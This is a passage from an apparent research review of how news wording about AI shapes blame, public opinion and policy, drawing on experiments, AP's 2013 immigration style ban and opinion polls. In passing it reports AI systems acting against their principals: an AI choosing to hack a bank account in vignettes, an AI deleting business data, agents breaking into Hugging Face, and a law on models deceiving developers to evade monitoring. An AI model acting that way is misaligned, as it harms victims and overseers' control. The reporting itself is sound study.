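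Hou and colleagues varied the wording of an explainer but described the harms in the same words for everyone, so they tested whether human-like language in the explainer affects how people later judge a separate accident. Petersen and Almor varied the account of the accident itself, which is closer to what a news editor does.

### Changing what the AI did

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied the facts of the story instead. In five experiments, British and American participants read about a bank account hack involving a person and an AI system, and rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

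| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

The user's blame differed by 37 points depending on whether the user or the AI chose the crime. Once the AI had chosen to hack, whether it had also chosen to seek money made almost no difference. However, people blamed humans more than AIs for doing the same thing. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person's blame score was 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision.

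Another experiment added the developer, who had either skipped safety tests or seen that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. People rated the developer's blame at around 80 in both cases. They blamed the user less than in the earlier experiment, but blamed the AI about as much. So in these stories, people could blame an AI for its own decision and still blame the developer heavily.

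Even a dry explanation of how an AI system works may affect whom readers blame. In the last experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, readers' blame of the user was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single system. The researchers recruited these groups separately, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment.

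Stuart and Kneer had earlier varied who polluted the groundwater in their story and what the polluter knew. People judged the pollution about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot had caused it, but their judgments did depend on whether the polluter in the story knew about the danger. A reporter who writes "the AI knew the advice was dangerous" is therefore making a claim that readers use to judge guilt, and needs as much evidence for "knew" as for any other accusation.

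### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

Courts cannot make an AI system pay damages, so any blame people put on it has to go somewhere else. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a November study in which 199 people in the US acted as jurors in two of four invented cases. One case involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and another an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company offering the AI (its deployer). The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

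In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them divided the fault for a leaked manuscript the same way, giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then moved the AI's 15% differently.

| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Raised everyone in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
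| Moved it, and more, to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted her share of the fault, she would receive $90,000 under the first juror's answer and $75,000 under the third juror's.

In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes jurors who raised everyone's share in proportion, which is how US courts commonly divide the share of a party that cannot pay. Without those jurors, it falls to 27%. The 73% figure is the right one only if the company should take on all of its AI's fault, as employers usually do for their employees. That position is legally reasonable, but jurors had no instruction to adopt it.

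Critics of human-like wording would expect people who see AI as human-like to blame it more, but Nguyen and colleagues found only weak correlations (0.12 and 0.11) that could easily be due to chance. One juror gave 65% of the fault to the AI that deleted the data and none to its maker, because the company had not been directly involved in the deletion. Critics worry about this excuse, but the juror gave the AI's behaviour as the reason. Every juror on a case read the same description, so the study cannot show whether different verbs would have changed the verdict.

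### Does human-like wording let companies off?

Of these studies, only the ones that changed the wording can test the claim directly.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Result for the company or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fausey and Boroditsky | Wording | No AI in the study; no change in CBS's fine |
| Petersen and Almor | Wording, with small differences in content | Average blame slightly higher; the model's result is unclear |
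| Hou and colleagues | Wording of articles read beforehand | No visible change |
| Epstein and colleagues | Wording and the AI's behaviour together | More responsibility |
| Stuart and Kneer | Who acted, what they knew and the outcome | Company's act judged as wrong as a human's or robot's |
| Carro and Lagnado | What the AI, user and developer did | Heavy blame for the developer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether jurors could blame the AI | Often did not take on all of the AI's share |

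In the experiments that changed the wording, making AI sound more human did not clearly reduce how much readers in general blamed the company, and in the art experiment the developer was held more responsible. Human-like wording may lead people with little experience of AI to blame the system more, but there is no good evidence that they then blame the company less. The likeliest exception is people with somewhat more experience, who may have blamed Health A.I. less under the agent wording, but the evidence for this is a few dozen students and a result reported inconsistently in the paper.

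How people are asked to assign blame also matters. The students in Petersen and Almor's study rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming the company less. Jurors have to make the shares of fault add up to 100%, so any fault they assign to the AI reduces someone else's share. If human-like wording makes people blame the AI, it could therefore do more harm in a courtroom than in a newspaper poll.

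Leaving the company out of a story is more likely to excuse it than using a human-like verb for the AI. Readers blamed Mrs. Smith less when the story said that the candle toppled than when it said that she toppled it. Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a report of an AI accident leaves out the company. Researchers could give each person one of four reports of an accident, with the AI as the subject or as a tool and with the company named or missing. If ratings of the company varied as much as they did in the Dr. A.I. study, about 330 people per version would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between any two versions. Until then, the safer edit to "the agent deleted the files" is to add whose agent it was.

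## Earlier stylebook changes and their measured effects

Newspaper readers see a paper's house style every day for years, and no experiment on AI wording has reproduced that exposure. The best evidence on its effects comes from immigration coverage. AP banned the phrase "illegal immigrant" in 2013. Over the next four years, support for tighter border security fell slightly in places whose newspapers relied heavily on AP, compared with places whose newspapers did not.

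### The ban and AP's reasons

In April 2013 AP told writers to use "illegal" only for an action, never for a person, except in direct quotations that a story needed. Colford, in *'Illegal immigrant' no more*, published the new entry with an explanation from Kathleen Carroll, then AP's executive editor. She defended the change on grounds of accuracy and of consistency with the rest of the stylebook, where AP had been removing labels for people, for example by preferring "diagnosed with schizophrenia" to "schizophrenic". AP also ruled out "undocumented", because a person may have many documents but not the ones needed for legal residence.

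Carroll did not say that the old phrase made readers hostile to immigrants. AP's case against human terms for AI also rests mainly on accuracy, so its reasons for a rule are little help in predicting whether the rule will change opinion.

Many journalists had not thought of "illegal immigrant" as loaded. In a 2013 Poynter column, the writing teacher Roy Peter Clark recalled recommending it as a fair compromise between "illegal alien" and "undocumented worker". AP's decision to drop the phrase changed his mind, partly because describing what a person did takes more reporting than attaching a label.

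The Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times and USA Today also dropped the phrase within weeks. But CJR's *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' or something else?* (2014) found that Reuters and The Wall Street Journal still preferred it twenty months later, and that papers owned by the same company differed. AP's own writers sometimes used it too, which a spokesman called "lapses from AP style".

### Comparing heavy and light users of AP

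Comparing newspapers before and after the Associated Press banned "illegal immigrant" in April 2013 would not isolate the effect of the ban, because the language was already changing. Pew Research Center found that "illegal alien" fell from 21% of the terms newspapers used for immigrants in the country illegally in 2007 to 5% in 2013. The San Antonio Express-News had barred "illegal immigrant" since 2008.

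Djourelova, then an economist at the University of Chicago, needed a group of readers whom the ban affected less, so she compared readers of outlets that print a lot of AP copy with readers of outlets that print little or none.

**Measuring reliance on AP.** For each outlet, she counted how many of its articles mentioning immigrants came from AP before the ban. Newspapers credited the agency at most 60% of the time, even when an article's opening was almost identical to AP's, so she did not rely on credits alone. She had software compare the opening of each article with AP stories from the day before, and counted the article as AP copy if more than half of the text matched.

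**Measuring the change in wording.** She then compared how often heavy and light users of AP printed "illegal immigrant" before and after April 2013.

To measure the change in opinion, she used circulation figures to work out how much the newspapers read in each US county relied on AP. She then matched this to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey that asks Americans which immigration policies they support. Her main analysis covers about 192,000 people in 2,143 counties between 2010 and 2017.

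In simplified form, the calculation is:

support for a policy = county effect + year effect + *b* × (after the ban × reliance on AP) + other characteristics

The county effect controls for lasting differences between places, such as distance from the Mexican border, and the year effect controls for anything that changed everywhere at once. *b* is the extra change in places that relied more on AP.

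Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for more border patrols fell from 58% to 55% in a county whose paper ran a lot of AP copy, and from 56% to 54% in a county whose paper ran none. The method would attribute only the 1-point difference between the two declines to the ban.

### What changed in print

After AP banned "illegal immigrant", the phrase almost disappeared from its own stories, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Djourelova's *Media persuasion through slanted language* (2020), an early version of the research, reported that articles using the phrase fell by 28% in outlets that relied on AP, relative to others. In the appendix to the published study, the share of immigrant-related articles using the phrase fell by 7.2 percentage points more in outlets with above-median reliance on AP than in the rest. The average share before the ban was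 about 25%, so the two estimates are close. Among daily print newspapers alone, the extra fall was 4.5 points.

Most of the change came from AP copy that outlets reprinted, not from their own reporters changing their habits. AP copy accounted for about three-quarters of the extra fall across all outlets, and nearly all of it among daily newspapers. Djourelova sorted newspapers by political leaning and found that the phrase became rarer in the AP copy printed by every group, including the most conservative. In the papers' own articles, it became rarer only in the most left-leaning quarter, and that result is weak.

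Djourelova's method would count a newspaper that followed AP's stylebook but printed no AP copy as a light user, so any change the newspaper made would reduce the measured effect of the ban. Djourelova therefore measured the influence of AP's news service better than that of its stylebook.

AP's approved substitutes, such as "living in the country illegally", became more common, but by much less than the banned phrase declined. Writers mostly stopped mentioning legal status, so the ban changed the information readers received as well as the wording.

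### What changed in opinion

After the ban, support for more border security fell by 0.8 percentage points for each standard deviation in counties' reliance on AP (the typical distance of a county from the average). That is about 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats on the question. Support also fell for fining businesses that employ unauthorised immigrants and for letting police question people about their immigration status. Opposition to granting legal status did not change significantly in any year.

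The effect took time to appear. For each standard deviation of AP reliance, Djourelova's estimates imply these differences in support for border security, compared with 2012:

| Survey year | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | −0.3 points | No |
| 2011 | −0.3 points | No |
| 2013, the year of the ban | −0.3 points | No |
| 2014 | −1.2 points | Yes |
| 2016 | −0.8 points | Yes |
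| 2017 | −1.4 points | Yes |

The differences between counties with heavy and light AP use were small and unsteady before 2013, which suggests that the two groups were not already diverging. The delay also matters for AI research, since a study that measured views only in the first few months after the ban would probably have found no effect.

Views changed most among people who called themselves moderates and had less contact with immigrants. The 2020 version of the study also found that the effect came mainly from frequent newspaper readers, as expected if the newspapers caused it.

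Djourelova also estimated the effect of the phrase "illegal immigrant" itself by dividing the change in opinion by the change in wording. Each additional standard deviation of reliance on AP reduced local papers' use of the phrase by about 1.7 points and support for border security by about 0.8 points. Taken literally, this means each one-point drop in the phrase's use reduced support by nearly half a point. In the average respondent's local papers, the share of immigrant-related articles using the phrase fell from 30% to 14%, which would imply a fall in support of about 7 points.

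That is a large effect for a two-word phrase. Broadcasters and websites also use AP, so people in AP-reliant counties may have met the change in places that a count of newspaper articles misses. If so, each use in a newspaper has a smaller effect than the division suggests, although the 0.8 points would still stand. After adjusting for county, year and other characteristics, Djourelova found no general link between how often local papers used the phrase and what residents thought. Random variation in small papers, which print few such articles, could hide a real link, but the finding is also consistent with a smaller effect than the division implies.

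### Checks that other things stayed the same

The study is more convincing than a simple correlation because Djourelova checked for several changes that should not have happened if the wording was responsible.

- Outlets that relied on AP did not publish more or less about immigration after the ban. Once she set aside the banned phrase and its substitutes, their coverage did not become more left-leaning or more positive either.
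- Newspaper circulation did not change, so the result does not come from conservative readers cancelling their subscriptions.
- Views on nine other subjects, including abortion, gay marriage, taxes and military intervention, did not change with reliance on AP.
- Reliance on Reuters, which did not change its wording in 2013, had no similar effect.

Djourelova also found no measurable effect on the Republican vote in presidential, Senate or House elections, or on approval of the president. A stylebook rule can apparently change people's answers about a policy without changing how they vote.

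In counties with more than one major newspaper, her estimated effect was nearly as large as in counties with a single dominant paper, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This may be because exposure is harder to measure when people have a choice of papers.

### Swapping one label for another

Laboratory and survey experiments on immigration labels have had mixed results. Djourelova collected six studies that compared a more favourable label with a less favourable one. The table shows how much the more favourable label changed negative views of immigrants or support for restrictions, relative to the average under the less favourable label.

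| More favourable wording | Less favourable wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Different words for the same group** | | |
| "undocumented workers" | "illegal aliens" | −10.6% |
| "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | −9.1% |
| "undocumented immigrant" | "illegal immigrant" | −8.1% |
| "undocumented immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" (Iowa caucuses) | No effect |
| "undocumented" or "unauthorized" | "illegal" | No effect |
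| "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented immigrant" | "illegal alien" | +12.7% |
| **Different information** | | |
| "immigrants" | "illegal immigrants" | −29.1% |
| "opportunity to become citizen" | "amnesty" | −17.8% |
| "Latino immigrants" | "undocumented Latino immigrants" | −6.3% |

Replacing a label with a near-synonym worked in three of six comparisons, had no effect in two and had the opposite effect in one. Changing the information worked in all three comparisons that tested it. One of the research teams tested both kinds of change and, according to The Journalist's Resource, concluded that the effect of word choice depends on the type of frame.

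AP's ban was mostly a change of information, because writers generally stopped mentioning legal status instead of finding a gentler word for it. The largest effect in the table, 29.1%, comes from the comparison that most resembles what happened in AP's copy. The 2013 case therefore does not prove that swapping one word for another, with the facts unchanged, shifts opinion.

### How the change travelled

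*Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes* (Firsin, 2026) examines the same ban's indirect effects. Attitudes to immigration also improved in areas whose residents had more Facebook ties to the counties that relied on AP. Further results suggest that people in those counties changed their minds and their contacts elsewhere followed. People who used social media for political information changed more.

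Djourelova's comparison therefore probably understates the total effect of the ban. If people in counties where papers rarely printed AP copy changed their views because of friends in counties where papers often did, the gap between the two groups shrank even though both had moved.

Discouraged language can also become more common despite a style rule. *The Language of Immigration Reporting*, by the advocacy group Define American and a centre at MIT, found that four large newspapers used labels the group considers dehumanising more often from 2014 to 2018. The Washington Post used terms such as "illegal immigrant" the most. AP's ban on that phrase could change the AP stories these papers printed, but it could not stop their own reporters, or the politicians they quoted, from using it.

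### Would a rule about AI do the same?

"Illegal immigrant" classifies a person as a lawbreaker and suggests a policy. "The model thinks" suggests no particular policy, since a reader could take it as a reason to trust the model, fear it or give it rights. Replacing "thinks" with "calculates" also doesn't change the facts reported, which makes it more like the label swaps that worked half the time. "Went rogue" and "lied" are closer to "illegal immigrant" because they are accusations of wrongdoing, but AP's rule on AI does not name either.

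The 2013 rule was also easier to enforce. It prohibited a short list of terms that an editor could search for, and AP offered approved alternatives. AP's AI guidance is weaker because it only tells writers to avoid human terms, which are an open-ended set of words. A search for "thinks" would mostly return sentences about people. The 2013 rule's effect depended on "illegal immigrant" nearly disappearing from AP's copy, and nobody has yet measured whether AP's AI stories changed.

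Readers also saw "illegal immigrant" far more often than they see a chatbot described as thinking. Suppose a newspaper runs 200 AP stories a year about immigration and 200 about language models. If 30% of the immigration stories contained the phrase, as in the average daily paper before the ban, removing it would change about 60 of them. If 8.8% of the language model stories attributed a mind to the model, as in Nguyen and Wischnewski's count, and AP's rule halved that share, about nine fewer stories would do so.

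Americans had argued about immigration along party lines for years before the Associated Press banned "illegal immigrant" in 2013, and Djourelova found that the ban affected moderates' views most. If fewer people have settled views on AI than on immigration, more of them resemble those moderates, and wording could matter more. However, the ban also had the most effect on people who had little contact with immigrants, while many people now use chatbots regularly and can compare a newspaper's description with their own experience.

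AP also reaches readers through fewer newspapers since Gannett and McClatchy dropped its service, and people follow AI through technology sites, podcasts and company announcements that AP does not edit. Firsin found that changes in attitudes can spread beyond the places where the wording changed, but some readers have to encounter the new wording first.

Taken together, these differences suggest a smaller effect for AI than for immigration, except perhaps among people who have not yet formed a view.

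### The same study for AP's AI rule

Researchers could still apply Djourelova's design to AI. They would need:

- AP's stories about AI from 2022 onwards, with stories from another agency for comparison, to see whether AP's own wording changed;
- the text of local newspapers over the same period, to measure how much AP copy each one printed before the rule and how its wording changed afterwards;
- circulation by county, including online readers, who are harder to place;
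- a large survey that recorded people's counties and asked the same questions about AI's abilities, dangers and makers before and after the rule;
- answers to unrelated questions, and data on chatbot use in each county.

The last item is important because ChatGPT spread while the rule was new. If people in AP-reliant counties took up chatbots more slowly than people elsewhere, their views of AI would differ for reasons unrelated to verb choice.

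Choosing a date is also difficult. Only a few months of chatbot coverage preceded the 2023 rule. More coverage preceded the September 2026 post, but the post mostly restated an existing rule and came two months after the Hugging Face break-in had changed the news. In 2013 AP changed one entry on one subject, while its 2023 chapter also told reporters to examine companies' claims and present-day harms. A change in readers' views could come from that advice instead of the advice on verbs. Djourelova's check that coverage had otherwise stayed the same might well fail for AI, and researchers would have to measure the topics of stories as well as their wording.

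Gannett and McClatchy's departures complicate the comparison because papers that relied heavily on AP in 2023 stopped using it a year later. They also allow a separate test. If AP's rule had been limiting wording that makes AI sound human, such wording should have increased in those papers after they dropped AP, compared with papers that kept it.

A change in opinion would be much harder to detect than a change in copy. Judging by the precision of her estimates, Djourelova's survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.7 points, slightly less than the 0.8 she found. If AP's AI rule changed a seventh as many stories, as in the example of nine against 60, and each change had the same influence, the effect would be about 0.1 points. Detecting that would take nearly seven million respondents, and even that many might not be enough, because the number of counties is fixed.

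Researchers could check for changes in the wording of AP's own AI stories without a survey. If the wording had not changed after August 2023, they would have no reason to look for an effect of the rule on public opinion through those stories.

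## Surveys of the public and evidence from lawmakers

Americans fear AI much more than they did in 2021, but they are no more likely to think it has a mind. If human-like wording frightened people by persuading them that machines think and feel, both the fear and the belief should have risen.

The figures on minds come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It is run by the Sentience Institute, a US nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. The institute has run the survey five times since 2021, each time asking the same 86 questions of a new sample of about 1,100 to 1,350 adults. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) called the early results the first nationally representative data on sentient AI (AI that could have experiences such as pleasure or pain).

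The table compares the first survey with the one from November 2026. Most of its figures come from Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The row on harm comes from Gault's *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). The last row comes from a separate Pew Research Center series, which Park reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

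| Share of US adults who | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Think some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |
| Expect sentient machines to harm humans | 69% | 82% |
| Think sentient AIs would deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
| Are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 52% |

The one-point fall in the first row is well within sampling error. With samples of this size, a real rise of 2 points or a real fall of 4 would also fit the data. An effect as small as the 0.8 points Djourelova found for immigration could therefore go undetected.

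Public belief that AI has emotions rose between 2021 and 2023, as chatbots arrived, but by 2026 it had returned to its 2021 level. News coverage and use of AI both grew greatly after 2023, so neither can have been steadily convincing the public that AI has feelings.

Estimates of public belief in AI sentience vary widely by pollster. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) compares two polls from 2023, in which 5% (Public First) and 19% (AIMS) of people thought some AI was already sentient. That 14-point gap is far larger than any effect a stylebook could plausibly have, so only asking the same question repeatedly can show a trend.

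Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the AIMS researchers, told Gault that opinions are changing because AI is no longer just science fiction for people. He mentioned low-quality AI content, data centres and job losses. The survey did not test his explanation, but people can object to all three without thinking that a machine has a mind.

### Fear before and after the break-in

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

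The whole rise in concern came in the period when ChatGPT spread and news sites began publishing far more about AI, including more about its dangers. AP's rule also dates from 2023. Pew's numbers can't show whether the rule helped to stop concern rising further or had no effect.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that the questions shape the answers a good deal. Pew offers a middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of people chose in 2026, leaving only 9% who were more excited than concerned. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, so that finding doesn't depend on one pollster's phrasing.

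Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After the break-in, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), an AP story about a poll that AP helps to run.

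Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is the most useful of these polls for a before-and-after comparison. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from its March poll. Two months of "went rogue" headlines had appeared between the two polls. The comparison is a weak test, because someone could be alarmed by a break-in at a software company without expecting it to affect her own daily life. Still, if the headlines had caused a panic, the figure would probably have changed.

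Quinnipiac also found that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing harm. Critics of "rogue" fear that the word shifts blame from AI companies to the machines. One poll cannot show whether it has done so, but 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

### "AI is like a friend"

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like ...". They surveyed about 1,000 people in each month the survey ran, between May 2023 and August 2024.

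After removing answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot, the researchers sorted most of the rest into 20 groups. The most common groups described AI as a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 57 people, or 0.5%, called AI a thief.

The researchers then ran the pronoun test on each metaphor. "AI is a teacher", for example, counted as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, a relative increase equivalent to going from 20 in every 100 metaphors to about 27. "Teacher", "friend" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less so.

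A person who compares AI to an assistant may only be describing what it does for them, so this may not reflect a growing belief that AI has a mind.

The other scores count against AP's argument that human terms overstate what AI can do. In these metaphors, human-likeness correlated positively with warmth (0.17) and very slightly negatively with competence (−0.07). Over the period, warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%, so people seem to have come to see AI as friendlier and, if anything, a little less able.

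Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it in future. Age, gender, ethnicity and frequency of AI use accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of both trust and willingness to use it, followed by how warm and competent their metaphors were. How human-like the metaphors were also predicted trust, but less strongly.

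The link varied between groups. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Older people gave more human-like metaphors and trusted it more. A newsroom that expected less human-like wording to reduce trust automatically would be wrong about at least one of these groups. The researchers say their data cannot show whether metaphors affect behaviour or using AI affects the metaphors.

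### An adviser called David

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, February 2026) shows how misleading such correlations can be, because it contains both a correlation and a randomised test of nearly the same question. In the experiment, 1,256 people, nearly all in the US, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot had a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, whether it was called "David" or had a bot number, and whether it wrote in a friendly or a mechanical style.

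People who saw the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for the kind of trust people place in someone who seems to care. But the randomly assigned designs made no significant difference to either kind of trust. One likely reason is that some people are more inclined than others both to see a machine as human and to think well of it, whatever it looks like.

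Another possible reason is that the designs were too weak. The most human-like version was rated only 0.57 points out of 7 higher on human-likeness than the most mechanical one. If the correlation between human-likeness and trust in competence were entirely causal, that difference would raise trust by about 0.12 points, which is too little to detect with groups of about 157 people. The result therefore shows that a strong correlation can coexist with an effect too small to detect, but it doesn't prove that human-like design has no effect on trust.

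The chatbot's writing style accounted for most of the difference in perceived human-likeness (0.29 points), and the photograph accounted for some (0.20). The name made almost no difference (0.01), so reporters may need to worry less about repeating "Claude" than about quoting its chattier replies.

The findings on risk are narrower than the title suggests. Reani and colleagues measured how risky people thought it would be to follow the investment advice, not how dangerous they thought AI was. Overall, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like perceived slightly *more* risk (a correlation of 0.10). When the researchers separated the possible routes, they found that human-likeness was linked to lower perceived risk through trust in the chatbot's competence, most strongly among people who knew little about finance. They say in the abstract that warmer feelings towards the chatbot also reduced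 perceived risk, but in their results these feelings went with slightly higher perceived risk or had no clear link to it.

### What else could have shaped these beliefs

A survey can find that people who read a lot about AI are more likely to think it has feelings, even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a sample of 1,000 people use chatbots every day. Among these 500, 60% read a lot of AI news, and 30% think chatbots have feelings whether or not they read much AI news. Among the other 500, the figures are 20% and 10%. A pollster who didn't ask about chatbot use would find that 25% of heavy readers think chatbots have feelings, compared with about 17% of everyone else. The pollster might well blame news coverage for the gap, although it comes entirely from chatbot use.

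Direct use of language models is a plausible alternative to news coverage as an explanation for public beliefs about AI, because so many people now use them. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% early in 2025. Among users, 22% said they had felt manipulated. Someone who feels manipulated while talking to a chatbot could conclude that chatbots have intentions without reading it in the news.

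It is unclear how using AI directly affects people's views of it. According to the line under Gault's headline, people dislike AI more the more they interact with it. AIMS cannot show that because it surveys different people each time, and the frequent users in Cheng's study trusted AI more. Belief that AI has emotions also fell after 2023 while use was growing, perhaps because people who use chatbots every day see more of the chatbots' mistakes.

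Films and marketing portrayed AI as human-like long before AP had a rule about it. People in Cheng's study brought up the Terminator, genies and fairy godmothers unprompted. "Assistant", one of the metaphors that became more common, is also what companies call their products. If reporters repeat the companies' word and users pick it up from the program itself, the news and the public will use the same language even if neither influenced the other.

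Surveys could separate these explanations only if the news changed for some people and not for others, while films, advertisements and chatbots stayed the same for both groups. Djourelova's study of immigration coverage met this condition, and it remains the only good evidence for the third link in the case for AP's rule, that changes in readers' beliefs add up to a change in public opinion. Surveys on AI show that opinion has shifted a great deal, mostly within one year, but they give no reason to attribute the shift to the verbs journalists use.

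### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Wording can affect AI policy through public opinion only if it moves opinion enough to matter to politicians. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 91% think national guardrails are important. Politicians who follow the polls already see a clear majority for regulation, and a shift of a point or two from different verbs would not change that.

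The public is less united on how serious the danger is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. AI policy in the US at first looked bipartisan. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to learn how new issues divide the parties. If voters now take their views on AI from party leaders, newspapers' word choice will matter less.

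Wording could also reach lawmakers directly, since they read the news. The best experiment on what gets their attention is Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. Late in 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, working with an AI think tank, emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Chance decided which of six emails each office received. The emails varied in two ways:

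- **Content:** a story about AI, expert information with a fact sheet, or only some background on the think tank, which served as the comparison.
- **Issue:** technological competition or ethics.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about growing competition between the US and China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in a lawmaker's office clicked a link or signed up for or attended a webinar on AI.

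Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the background email, about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the stories. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expertise. Ethics drew as much interest as competition. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

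The emails in the experiment differed in what they told lawmakers, not in their verbs, so the experiment is closer to the Doomsday articles than to a style rule. It also measured interest, which comes well before a vote, and it took place a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a view on language models.

The same design could test wording. Half the offices might receive the sentence "An algorithm accused an innocent man", and the other half "Police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software wrongly matched his photograph". With about 3,650 offices in each half and one in ten responding, researchers could detect a difference of about 2 percentage points. That is more than half the effect of sending a story at all, so detecting a smaller effect would require many more offices or several emails to each office.

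Research on how people try to influence AI policy has also focused mostly on issues rather than wording. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) describes three frames that groups promote to policymakers, which present AI as a matter of economics, rivalry between countries or ethics. Each frame defines the problem for lawmakers, but a lobbyist could argue any of them in AP's preferred wording or in the most human-like wording available.

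### The words officials use

In July 2024 the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists 12 risks, and the second is "confabulation". NIST defines this as producing confidently stated but false content that may mislead or deceive users, and it treats "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for the same thing.

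A footnote suggests that NIST chose "confabulation" because some people who commented on the guide had pointed out that "hallucination" and "fabrication" give AI human characteristics, which is itself a risk. NIST also lists inappropriate anthropomorphism among the dangers of people working with AI. "Confabulation" is a term for human patients too, but NIST also explains that models predict the next word and that this method can produce falsehoods as well as facts. That explanation is more informative for officials than any of the three names.

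The word "confabulation" probably didn't come from the news. NIST doesn't say whether its commenters were academics, companies or campaigners, but it consulted a public working group, and AP attributes the word to people in the AI field. The officials were stricter than reporters on this point, because newspapers kept writing "hallucinate".

"Deceive" has a different history, since a state law attributed deception to a model ten months before the Hugging Face headlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers to report certain safety incidents, including those in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law exempts tests designed to bring out this behaviour. Safety researchers run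 such tests, so the wording most likely came from them and from the companies that employ many of them.

Quinnipiac University's poll release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that may have come from the news. The release calls the agents "autonomous" when it reports the question about which danger worries people more. Lawmakers read polls, so the release's wording may reach them too.

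Nobody seems to have counted how often "rogue", "lie" and "deceive" appear in the hearings, bills and official statements of 2025 and 2026. There is therefore very little evidence on verbs for the fourth link in the case for AP's rule, which runs from public opinion or news coverage to policy. The legislator experiment shows that an email's content can win lawmakers' attention, and the wording of the two official texts probably came from specialists.

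Researchers could make this count from public records. For each word, they would need the date when officials first applied it to AI, and the dates when it became common in news stories, company announcements and research papers. If "rogue" appeared in hearings only after July 2026, the headlines might have influenced officials, but OpenAI's disclosures and the researchers' report came out in the same few weeks, so dates alone could not show which source mattered. Quotations would be better evidence, because a senator who reads "went rogue" aloud from a newspaper shows where she got the phrase.
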